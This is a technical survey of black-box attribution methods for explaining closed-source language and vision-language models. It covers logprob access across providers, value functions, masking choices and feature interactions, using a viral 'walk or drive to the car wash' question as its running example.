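# Explaining abstract and compositional reasoning in closed-source language and vision-language models by black-box attribution

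## Background: models that can only be queried, and what it means to explain their reasoning

Black-box attribution methods use only an AI model's inputs and outputs to explain why it produced a particular output. A researcher hides or changes parts of an input, sends the altered versions to the model, and works out from the responses which parts the original output depended on. Researchers apply these methods to language models, which take in text and produce text, and to vision-language models, which also take in images. The methods matter most for closed-source models, whose developers withhold the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and all internal activity. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, noted that the most powerful generative models were closed-source, running on their owners' computers where outsiders could only query them.

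A question that went around social media in February 2026 shows the difficulty. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the company's scientist Chris Hay attributed most of the failures to smaller models and to models with their extended "thinking" switched off. That probably explains some of the failures, but when Li and colleagues asked the July 2026 versions of ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on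 average.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) investigated why one closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got the question wrong, and could do so only by changing the prompt. Given the bare question, with the distance set at 100 meters, the model failed all 20 times. It answered correctly 6 times out of 20 when the prompt added facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway at home, and 17 times when the prompt told it to write out the situation and the task before recommending an action. This is a small study of one question, and Jo acknowledges that it cannot show what happened inside the model to make the difference.

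Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, went a little further with the same method. They collected failures on similar questions, chosen to trip models up, and then asked the failing models about the overlooked fact without the planning task. The models often supplied the fact, so ignorance is a poor explanation for many of these errors. The open question is why a fact the model could supply had so little effect on its answer.

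### What goes in and what comes out

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are short runs of characters. In Dobriban's example, "encoded" might become "en", "code" and "d". From the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

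*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with the text "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three tokens. The last column adds the logprob, which is the natural logarithm of the probability.

| Next token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.659 | −0.42 |
| ball | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.242 | −1.42 |
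| car | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.099 | −2.32 |

A logprob is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token. The gap between two logprobs equals the gap between the two logits (1.0 for "cat" and "ball"), because the softmax uses the same divisor for every token, which cancels out. An outsider who gets logprobs can therefore recover differences between logits without seeing the logits.

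Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a Google guide for developers, gives the example of a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The label "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, or about 98 percent, and "Positive" has −4.8219, which is under 1 percent. Logprobs show how strongly the model favored each label, but they are still outputs and do not reveal the computation behind them. Dong therefore oversells the feature in announcing that the model's reasoning is no longer a black box.

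To write a whole answer, the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is often a random draw weighted by the probabilities, which is why Jo had to ask the same question 20 times. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a worked example in which the same logits give the leading token a probability of 87 percent at temperature 0.5, 64 percent at 1 and 45 percent at 2.

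A vision-language model adds image processing to a language model. In the common design that Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a visual encoder divides the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the remaining steps for one such model. In that model, a trained component called the projector converts the vectors into the format of text tokens, and the resulting image tokens join the text tokens in a single sequence. The language model then predicts the next token as before, with the image as part of the context. The encoder in that study divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which produces 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens.

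Outsiders know less about closed models. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* counts a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image as 32 × 32 patches, but this is a billing rule and may not match the model's design.

For attribution, the researcher chooses which parts of the input to treat as single units, called features. A feature can be a word, a sentence, a whole document, or a region of an image. One feature may cover many tokens, and the researcher can define it without knowing the patch size.

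### Explaining from inside and from outside

A researcher who has a model's weights can run the model and record its activations, the numbers each layer computes. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each number of the input, or switch off an internal component and run the model again. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) places the study of internal components under mechanistic interpretability and separates it from feature attribution, which credits parts of the input, and data attribution, which traces a behavior to training examples.

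Commercial interfaces rule out most of this. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that users of proprietary models cannot access gradients or attention weights, the numbers that govern how a model mixes information between tokens. It also warns that attention weights, even when available, are often a poor guide to what drove the text. Dobriban cautions that internal information from networks this complicated is hard to use. Having the weights is still a large advantage, but it does not by itself provide an explanation.

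Attribution by changing the input works on any model, but it takes many queries, and the results are noisy if the model writes a new answer each time. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) avoids much of this by holding the closed model's answer fixed and computing the scores on a smaller open model. The scores then describe the smaller model's probabilities, so using them to explain the closed model assumes that both models react similarly to changes in the input.

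*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for finding joint effects among many features with relatively few queries. The paper argues that a model's stated reasons are just more output, with the same weaknesses as the answer they are supposed to explain. In Jo's results, for example, roughly a tenth of the failed responses acknowledged that the car needed to be at the car wash and then recommended walking anyway.

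### One score per feature

The best-known methods for explaining a model from only its inputs and outputs are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. Both yield marginal attributions, meaning one importance score per feature. SHAP borrows from game theory, treating features as players who share a payoff. A feature's score is its average effect on the output when it is added to different groups of the other features. LIME fits a linear function to the model's responses to many altered inputs. In this function, every feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

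Giving each word a fixed score cannot adequately explain how a model classifies "Her acting never fails to impress", Kang and colleagues' running example. The sentence is praise. Marginal methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although few readers would call "fails" a positive word. Removing "never" flips the model's prediction to negative.

Invented numbers show how the odd scores arise. Suppose we vary only these two words, keep the other four in place, and the model gives the positivity scores in the middle column.

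| Which of the two words remain | Model's score | Score the marginal attributions predict |
|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | +3 | +3 |
| "fails" only | −2 | +1.5 |
| "never" only | −1 | +2.5 |
| neither | +1 | +1 |

Adding "never" to the sentence lowers the score by 2 (from +1 to −1) when "fails" is absent and raises it by 5 (from −2 to +3) when "fails" is present. The SHAP score for "never" is the average of these two effects, +1.5. For "fails", the two effects are −3 and +4, so its SHAP score is +0.5. An unweighted linear fit to the four values, the simplest version of what LIME does, also assigns +1.5 to "never" and +0.5 to "fails".

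Each word on its own makes the sentence worse, but both get positive scores because the large gain from having them together is split between them. The scores add up to the correct total (1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3), so a reader who checked only the full sentence would find nothing wrong, but would badly mispredict the effect of removing one word. A list with one number per word cannot show the interaction, which is the part of a group's joint effect that remains after subtracting the effects of its smaller subgroups.

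### Compositional and abstract reasoning

Kang and colleagues present their two case studies as demonstrations of abstract reasoning in a closed-source language model and compositional reasoning in a vision-language model. The closed-source model gets its question wrong, so that case explains a failure, and the vision-language model has open weights. They define neither "abstract reasoning" nor "compositional reasoning", and both terms need a plain definition before anyone can say whether an attribution is evidence about them.

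Compositional reasoning is working out an answer from the meanings of the parts and how they combine, so that the same rule works for new combinations. A reader who understands "never fails to impress" this way will recognize "never fails to annoy" as a complaint without having seen the phrase before. In images, compositional reasoning is needed to tell a red cup on a blue book from a blue cup on a red book. A model that only detects red, blue, a cup and a book cannot distinguish the two scenes, because both contain all four.

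Abstract reasoning is applying a relation or rule independently of its usual wording or objects. The rule behind the car-wash question is that a thing that needs a service has to be where the service is, which also applies to a flat tire and a tire shop. Understanding the rule includes knowing when it doesn't matter. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp reverses the action that human raters prefer, because a person can carry a lamp. A visual example is a set of four pictures of two objects each, with the smaller object inside the larger one in three pictures and beside it in the fourth. Picking out the fourth requires recognizing the relation "inside", regardless of what the objects are.

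### Which inputs, whether jointly, and by what procedure

Explaining the reasoning behind an answer can mean identifying which inputs mattered, whether they mattered jointly, or what procedure the model used to combine them. People easily confuse these meanings. The car wash problem helps to distinguish them because Li and colleagues also studied it on seven open-weight models, where they could compare the exact logprobs of WALK and DRIVE.

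Changing or blanking out the distance moved every model toward DRIVE, while doing the same to the purpose of the trip had smaller effects in no consistent direction. The sizes of these effects depended heavily on the replacement text, so Li and colleagues treat this result as qualitative.

To test whether distance and purpose mattered jointly, Li and colleagues moved the destination from 10 meters to 100 kilometers away, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop. For a sensible person the two inputs interact strongly, since distance decides whether to walk or drive for coffee but is irrelevant to the car wash. In the models, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both trips, and the car wash only shifted it toward driving by a roughly constant amount, so the two influences were approximately additive. One of the seven models, GPT-OSS-120B, did favor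 DRIVE on the car-wash question, and a test that counted right answers would have marked it correct. But its curve had the same shape as the others and merely started lower.

Even a strong interaction would not have shown which procedure the model used. A model that works out where the car has to be would show one, but so might a model that had learned the viral question and its answer in training. The two would answer differently in a new case, such as a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card, where the second model would still answer "drive". Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar on the 100 pairs. It chose the action that respects the hidden requirement in almost every trial where the requirement applied, but also in 18 percent of trials where it did not, compared with about 10 percent for the human raters.

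Attribution directly measures which inputs mattered and, if the method covers interactions, whether they mattered jointly. How the model combined them is in dispute. Two models that respond identically to every altered input will receive identical attributions, no matter how differently they compute internally.

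## What a closed model returns, and how its response becomes a number

Attribution compares a model's responses to many altered inputs, so the researcher must first turn each response into a number. The rule for this is the value function, f(S), where S is the set of features left in the query after the researcher hides the rest. Each choice of S is a mask. For the car wash question, f(S) could be how strongly the model favors "drive" over "walk" when the query contains only the sentences in S. The most precise value functions need logprobs, which the strongest closed models of December 2026 mostly do not provide.

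### What the main providers return

Current models often write out reasoning before they answer, and the user sees only part of it or none. OpenAI lets developers set how much a model reasons, and access to logprobs depends on that setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove logprobs, temperature and top_p (which limits the random draw to the most likely tokens) from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so outsiders cannot get logprobs from those two models. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 models.

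Developers noticed the restriction with GPT-5. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer had used logprobs to gauge the model's confidence and lost them on moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Another replied that OpenAI had not offered logprobs for any reasoning model since o1-preview. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got the chosen token's logprob from later models (GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), in at least some cases with reasoning switched off. Asking for two or more alternative tokens worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on the models after it, though one user eventually got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. Access to logprobs therefore seems to depend more on whether the model reasons than on its generation, which fits OpenAI's rule for GPT-6.

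The evidence on Google is thinner. In 2025, Google promoted logprobs for Gemini in the guide by Dong. J_Kvt, a developer, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. According to the reply, this was intended and the 3.X models no longer return logprobs. The thread is not a published policy, and it does not cover Gemini 4.

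Developers cannot switch off reasoning in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature and other sampling settings, and the interface rejects requests in which the developer writes the start of the model's answer. No setting returns the raw reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Developers get no reasoning text by default, but they can request a summary written by a different model. If they ask the model to put its reasoning in the answer, it may refuse. The sample responses in the documentation contain no logprobs.

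Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. With Claude 4, Anthropic switched to summaries and referred customers who needed the full text to its sales team. Developers can still have Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answer without reasoning first, except at the two highest effort levels.

A minority of services returned logprobs in 2025. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23 percent) returned logprobs on request. These included xAI's models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, but also many open-weight models, which researchers could run themselves.

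### Scores that need logprobs

What the provider returns limits the choice of value function and largely determines the cost.

| Value function f(S) | What the provider must return | Responses per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob of answer A minus logprob of answer B | Logprobs of both tokens | One, or a few to average out noise |
| Logprob of a fixed answer | Logprobs of text that the researcher supplies | One, or a few to average out noise |
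| Share of responses that give answer A | Text | About 100 for a standard error of 0.05 near 50 percent |
| Similarity to the original response, or a judge model's score | Text | Several, often dozens |

If the model has to answer with one of two words, the natural score is the difference between their logprobs. For the car wash, f(S) would be the logprob of "drive" minus the logprob of "walk". A score of 0 means the two words are equally likely, and a score of 2 means "drive" is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as "walk". The score changes even when the probabilities shift too little to change the answer.

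The score depends only on the probabilities of the two words. Suppose hiding a sentence makes the model ask for clarification, so that "drive" falls from 60 percent to 0.6 percent and "walk" from 30 percent to 0.3 percent. The difference in log probability is 0.69 both times, so the score does not change. The answer also has to be the first thing the model writes. A model that would normally open with "You should" needs an instruction to reply in one word, and instructions about how to answer can change the answer, as Jo found.

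Providers that return logprobs list only the most likely tokens, between 5 and 20 of them in Chauvin and colleagues' survey. If "drive" is not on the list, the researcher knows only that its logprob is no higher than the lowest one shown. Chauvin and colleagues fill such gaps with that lowest value. If "walk" has a logprob of −0.01 and the last token on the list has −9, the filled-in score is −8.99, but the true score could be much lower. Differences between masks that all leave "drive" off the list also partly disappear. If the provider returns a logprob only for the chosen token, the researcher can compare that token only with all other tokens combined.

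For a longer answer, the researcher can keep the text fixed and add up the logprobs of its tokens, each given the masked prompt and the preceding tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 have logprobs of −0.22, −0.11 and −0.69. These sum to −1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36 for the whole answer. This method requires an interface that returns logprobs for supplied text, but a chat interface normally returns them only for text the model has just generated. Because of this limit, Picov and Goru moved this step to a smaller open model.

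The total measures support for one exact wording, so it falls even when a masked prompt leads the model to give the same advice in other words. In a long answer, many tokens are easy to predict from the words just before them, whatever the prompt contains, so a few tokens may account for most of the change in the total.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* puts such totals on a common scale, with the empty prompt at 0 and the full prompt at 1. If the answer's total is −60 with the empty prompt and −20 with the full one, a masked prompt with a total of −30 gets a score of (−30 + 60) / (−20 + 60) = 0.75. The formula caps scores at 1, so it cannot show when removing a sentence from the full prompt makes the answer more likely.

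### Scores from text alone

Without logprobs, a researcher can send the same masked prompt n times and count how often the model gives a particular answer. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 50 percent and a standard error of 0.05, each mask needs n = 0.25 / 0.0025 = 100 calls.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A query with 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, costs 1.6 cents. A study with 1,000 masks would cost $16 with one response per mask and $1,600 with 100, before any discount for repeated prompts.

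Counting answers works on any model, but it cannot measure small probabilities accurately. If "drive" appears in none of 100 responses, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. A logprob would distinguish 0.01 percent from 1 percent, so it would show when a sentence had made "drive" a hundred times more likely. The rate also depends on the temperature, which Anthropic sets for Fable 5.2 and users cannot change.

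Open-ended responses have no fixed set of answers to count, so the researcher can instead measure how similar each response is to the original one. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when the model represents the texts as similar. This score measures how much a response changed, but not what changed. Two responses with mostly the same wording can score as nearly identical even if one recommends walking and the other driving, while a change of tone may lower the score a lot. A judge model can rate the advice alone, but its mistakes then affect the scores, and a closed judge model may change during the study.

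### Attribution without logprobs

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) developed distribution-based sensitivity analysis for models that return only text. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ, so a single pair reveals little about the effect of a word, and their method compares batches of responses instead.

For each word in the prompt, GPT-4 suggests synonyms, such as "accused", "respondent" and "litigant" for "defendant". The researcher swaps one in and collects a batch of responses, 40 in the sample code. An embedding model then converts this batch and a batch of responses to the original prompt into vectors. The word's score is the energy distance between the two batches:

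2 × (average distance between batches) − (average distance within the original batch) − (average distance within the altered batch)

If the synonym makes no difference, responses are about as far apart within a batch as between batches, and the score is close to zero. With invented average distances of 0.30 between the batches and 0.20 and 0.22 within them, the score is 2 × 0.30 − (0.20 + 0.22) = 0.18. To check whether chance could produce such a score, the method shuffles all 80 responses into two random batches 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as large as the original. The method then averages the scores and the p-values over all the synonyms of a word. An average of p-values does not have the usual meaning of a p-value, so claims of significance need some caution.

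Rauba and colleagues demonstrated the method on a software contract, where words such as "agreement" and "California" strongly influenced the response and "governed" had little effect. They concluded that the model focuses on the critical terms. But nobody knows how much each word should have mattered, so the example shows only that the result looks sensible. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which they took as a sign that the model is stable. This result could equally mean that they collected too few responses to detect an effect.

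They also compared how seven models ranked the words of a prompt. They cite GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of relatively similar models, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.44. Noise may explain part of the disagreement, because the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fluctuated when the batches were small and stabilized as they grew.

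Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't measure the same thing as hiding it. A model may rely heavily on "defendant" and still respond the same way to "accused" because it treats the two words alike, so the word gets a low score. Since the method changes one word at a time, it also cannot detect interactions between words. It still requires many responses. A prompt with 50 different words and three synonyms for each takes 150 batches of 40, or 6,000 responses, plus 40 for the original prompt.

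*Sentence-Level Attribution* needs fewer queries to explain each prompt because it moves them into a training stage. The target model answers a large set of prompts, and a small network learns to tell these real prompt-response pairs from false ones. The network gives each pair a number, the energy, which should be low for real pairs. Some false pairs contain responses by people or other models, from which the network learns the target's style. Others match part of a prompt with part of the response to a different prompt, from which it learns which parts belong together.

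A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a given sentence of the response. Training rewards selections that have low energy with the response sentence and leave the remaining prompt sentences with high energy, and it penalizes long selections. It takes 20,000 queries to the target model, and the interpreter can then explain new responses without further queries. The text-only version of LIME in the same study uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so it reaches the same total after 20 prompts.

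The energy network picked the prompt sentence behind a GPT-4o mini response over a decoy on the same topic 95 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a version trained without the mismatched parts. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these test cases, so they test whether the network recognizes logical connections between texts. The real reasons for GPT-4o mini's responses could be different.

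Explanations of the same response can differ widely. In one example, a user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and wants an explanation suited to a five-year-old. The response talks about a box of cookies. The interpreter attributed 82 percent of the response to the request for a simple explanation and 18 percent to the question. GPT-4o, rating the same sentences, attributed 70 percent to the question and nothing to the request for simplicity. Both readings are plausible, and only new queries that omit one sentence or the other could show which is closer to the sentences' actual influence.

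The study ran such removal tests on two open-weight models that wrote short biographies from lists of facts. For each method, it measured how well the model preserved a target sentence when given only the facts the method selected, and again when given only the other facts. The table shows the first result minus the second for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so higher is better.

| Method of selecting facts | Judge model | Cosine similarity | Logprob of the target sentence |
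|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in facts and response | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |

Simple word matching ranks last when scored by the judge model but first by a wide margin when scored by logprobs, even though the selected facts are the same. The judge decides whether the new text implies or contradicts the target sentence. Because the formula leaves out the option "neither", an irrelevant text can still get a middling score. The interpreter needs fewer queries than LIME but does worse on all three measures. It also can't account for changes in the target model after training.

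### Noise and drift

Identical requests can return different logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprob of each token fluctuated around an average. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the logprobs. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation, because the logits themselves vary.

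This noise is a bigger problem for interactions than for single scores. The interaction between two features combines four values of f(S), measured with both features, with each one alone and with neither. If the errors are independent, its standard error is twice that of a single value. An answer rate with a standard error of 0.05 therefore gives an interaction with a standard error of 0.10, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 400 samples per mask. Searching many combinations also adds false positives. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5 percent level nine or ten would look significant by chance.

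Methods such as LIME and SPEX fit a simple function, the surrogate, to the results for all masks together. Errors partly cancel in the fit, so the researcher often needs far fewer than 100 samples per mask. But noise also limits how well any surrogate can appear to fit. Suppose the true answer rate averages 50 percent across masks, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even a surrogate that gave the exact rate for every mask would predict only 16 percent of the variation in the observed rates with one sample per mask. It would predict 66 percent with ten samples and 95 percent with 100, so a poor fit may mean that the researcher took too few samples.

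Models also change during a study. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared each day's average logprobs with those of the day before. They counted a change only if the averages moved by more than 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in a typical probability, and by far more than was normal for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The strict threshold could miss smaller changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

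Collecting more samples does not remove the effect of a model update partway through an experiment. For example, a researcher might explain "Her acting never fails to impress" by first running 500 masks that keep "never" and then 500 that hide it. If an update in between raises every score by 0.5, the researcher will wrongly attribute that increase to hiding "never". Running the masks in random order spreads the shift across all the features, and resending the full prompt at intervals shows when it happened. Neither precaution helps much if the update changed how the model combines its inputs, because the attributions then describe a mixture of two models.

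Dated versions reduce the risk. OpenAI lists them for older models, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, but its GPT-6 guide uses undated names like gpt-6-astra. Access can also change or end. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues had been sending. OpenAI also set a shutdown date of August 10, 2026, for gpt-5.3-chat-latest.

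### When the model reasons before it answers

When a model reasons before answering, it computes the answer's logprob after writing its reasoning, so the logprob depends on that particular reasoning as well as on the features in S. If the reasoning concludes that the car must be at the car wash, "drive" will be almost certain, even if the model could easily have reached "walk" by different reasoning.

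Suppose the model's reasoning favors driving in 70 percent of runs, and the model then answers "drive" with a probability of 99 percent, against 1 percent in the other runs. Overall it answers "drive" 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 69.6 percent of the time, but a single query would show either 99 percent or 1 percent. To estimate the overall logprob gap from many queries, the researcher has to average the probabilities before taking logarithms. The gap is +4.6 in 70 percent of runs and −4.6 in the rest, so averaging the gaps directly gives 1.84, whereas the gap for the true overall rate is 0.83.

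The logprob of a fixed answer has the same defect, since the researcher would have to add up the answer's probability over every possible piece of reasoning. Counting answers across repeated responses avoids this problem because each response comes with new reasoning. This makes counting the soundest score for a reasoning model with a short list of possible answers, although the researcher pays for the hidden tokens in every response.

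Masks can also change how much the model reasons. Claude's current models may skip reasoning for simple requests. Hiding half of a prompt could make the question look simple, and the researcher would then be comparing answers produced with reasoning to answers produced without it. A confusing masked prompt may instead make the model reason for so long that it reaches the output token limit before writing an answer, since reasoning counts toward that limit. Dropping these empty responses would bias the results toward masks that were easier for the model.

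A summary of the reasoning might reveal some of this, but another model wrote it, so a change in the summary may come from the summarizer. Switching reasoning off, where the provider allows it, makes the scores cheaper and brings back logprobs on some OpenAI models, but it also changes the behavior under study. IBM's Hay said many of the car wash failures happened because models answered with reasoning switched off, and an attribution that explains those failures may not apply to the same model when it reasons first.

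## Hiding parts of the input and defining an interaction

A model cannot run on an input with gaps, so to compute f(S), the researcher must replace the hidden parts or close the gaps they leave. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as variations on removing features. They differ in how they remove features, which model behavior they analyze, and how they summarize each feature's influence. The value function specifies the behavior to analyze. The other two choices remain open, and both affect what it means for two features to interact.

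### Dividing the input

The researcher first divides the input into features. Kang and colleagues used a standard program to split text into words or sentences, and divided images into a grid of cells.

Which interactions exist, and how many, depends on both the model and how the researcher divides the input into features. If "never" and "fails" are separate features in "Her acting never fails to impress", they interact strongly. If the researcher treats "never fails" as one feature, the same effect becomes that feature's individual score and the interaction disappears. Conversely, a fine grid over an image can cut a dog into six cells, which may then interact even if the model recognizes the dog as a single object.

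### Ways of hiding a feature

Suppose the researcher wants to hide "never" in the same sentence.

| Method | What the model receives | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Her acting fails to impress | How does the model respond to the shorter text? |
| Placeholder | Her acting ___ fails to impress | How does it respond when a word is visibly missing? |
| Neutral replacement | Her acting sometimes fails to impress | How does it respond to a blander word in the same place? |
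| Average over plausible replacements | Several versions, with "never", "often", "rarely" and so on | What is the average response, given only the other words? |

These questions can have very different answers. Deleting "never" turns praise into a complaint, so the change in the score reflects the difference between two opposite sentences, not the effect of not knowing the word. Averaging over replacements comes closer to measuring that effect, but if "never" is by far the most likely word in that position, most of the versions will contain it and the score will hardly change.

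Deleting words works through any chat interface, but *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) warns that it often breaks the grammar and makes the model's output erratic. One variant it proposes uses GPT-4o mini to replace the hidden words with neutral substitutes. This keeps the sentence intact, but the result depends on which substitutes the second model generates.

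Kang and colleagues used the token that some models reserve for unknown words as a placeholder. Researchers disagree about whether such tokens represent missing information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) holds that a dedicated mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), this is true only of models that were trained to fill in masked tokens, as its own model was. Ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, never learned to treat any token as missing information.

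The second view is more convincing for closed models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity* inserts its mask token among the vectors inside the model, which requires access to the weights. Someone using a chat interface can only type the token's name into the prompt, where the model probably processes it as an odd bit of text. The model might then respond as if the prompt were a redacted document or a fill-in-the-blank exercise.

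Deleting a patch from the middle of an image would leave a hole, so researchers cover the patch with black, gray, noise or a blurred version of the original. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs image regions and replaces question tokens with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. Kang and colleagues also blurred their image cells. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves colors and rough shapes behind, so an orange smudge next to a dog may still suggest a ball.

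*InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes filling in a fixed value from two ways of averaging over replacements. The marginal version draws replacements from the data regardless of the rest of the input, so a patch of car door might end up beside the dog. The conditional version draws only replacements that fit the rest of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this avoids unnatural inputs but requires a model of which replacements are plausible. That model could plausibly replace a ball next to a playing dog with another ball, which would make the original ball seem unimportant.

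For text, the target model itself can supply the plausibility estimates. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's next-token probabilities to calculate how likely a response would be without the information from one prompt token. This avoids inserting foreign text into the prompt, but the strongest closed models do not provide these probabilities.

### Unnatural inputs

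A masked input may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model may then respond more to the strangeness of the input than to the loss of information. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image classifier that correctly found a tumor in a brain scan but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they blacked out patches that did not contain the tumor. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions toward "healthy" even when they left the central patches, where tumors were most likely to be, unmasked. An attribution method would treat the irrelevant patches as evidence for a tumor.

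Sridhar and colleagues correct the skew by fitting a simple function that adjusts the classifier's logits on masked inputs. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the model did. But the fitting treats the prediction on the complete input as the right answer for every masked version, even those that hide the tumor, so some of what it corrects may be a real effect of losing information. The method also needs logits or probabilities for many masked inputs, and Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some closed models.

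An unsuitable mask can have a larger effect than the one the researcher wants to measure. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, kept a model's response fixed and measured how much its average logprob per token fell when they hid one of the documents in the prompt. Replacing every token of a random text passage with the same average vector lowered the logprob by 1.70, whichever passage they chose, which makes each response token about 5.5 times less likely. Using blank tokens instead lowered it by only 0.03. For comparison, hiding the document their method ranked most important lowered it by about 0.31 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

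Yan and colleagues got nearly the same results on video and audio when they masked with the average vector as when they used black frames or silence. The risk therefore depends on the type of input, and a mask that works on video may fail badly on text.

A completely masked input should give the model no information on which to base an answer. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that image classifiers still confidently predicted particular classes for most of the "empty" images they tried. They also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the images natural. Using another model to fill the masked areas with realistic content did not solve the problem.

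### How far the choice of mask changes the results

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods with a deletion test, which hides the pixels that a method ranks as most important and records how quickly the model's score for its original answer falls. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on how the pixels were hidden. Picard and colleagues proved that this can happen even for a linear model, where one group of methods is optimal if pixels are set to zero and another is optimal if random noise is added.

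*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a similar reversal on 198 maps of defects in silicon wafers. When hidden regions were filled with zeros, explanations of a small vision transformer ranked best. When they were blurred instead, explanations of a convolutional network ranked best and those of the two transformers ranked worst. Zero is the normal background value in these maps, so even the ranking from a natural-looking fill changed under another reasonable choice.

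Results for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for images, look steadier across fills. Its insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the most important parts first. The score is higher when the model needs fewer parts to recover its answer. It was 0.875 with gray as the fill, 0.882 with the image's average color and 0.786 with black, which scored lower mostly because it disrupted the satellite images. But Picard and colleagues found that 80 percent of the score in insertion tests builds up while the images are still very unnatural, so similar scores across fills are weaker evidence of steadiness than they appear to be.

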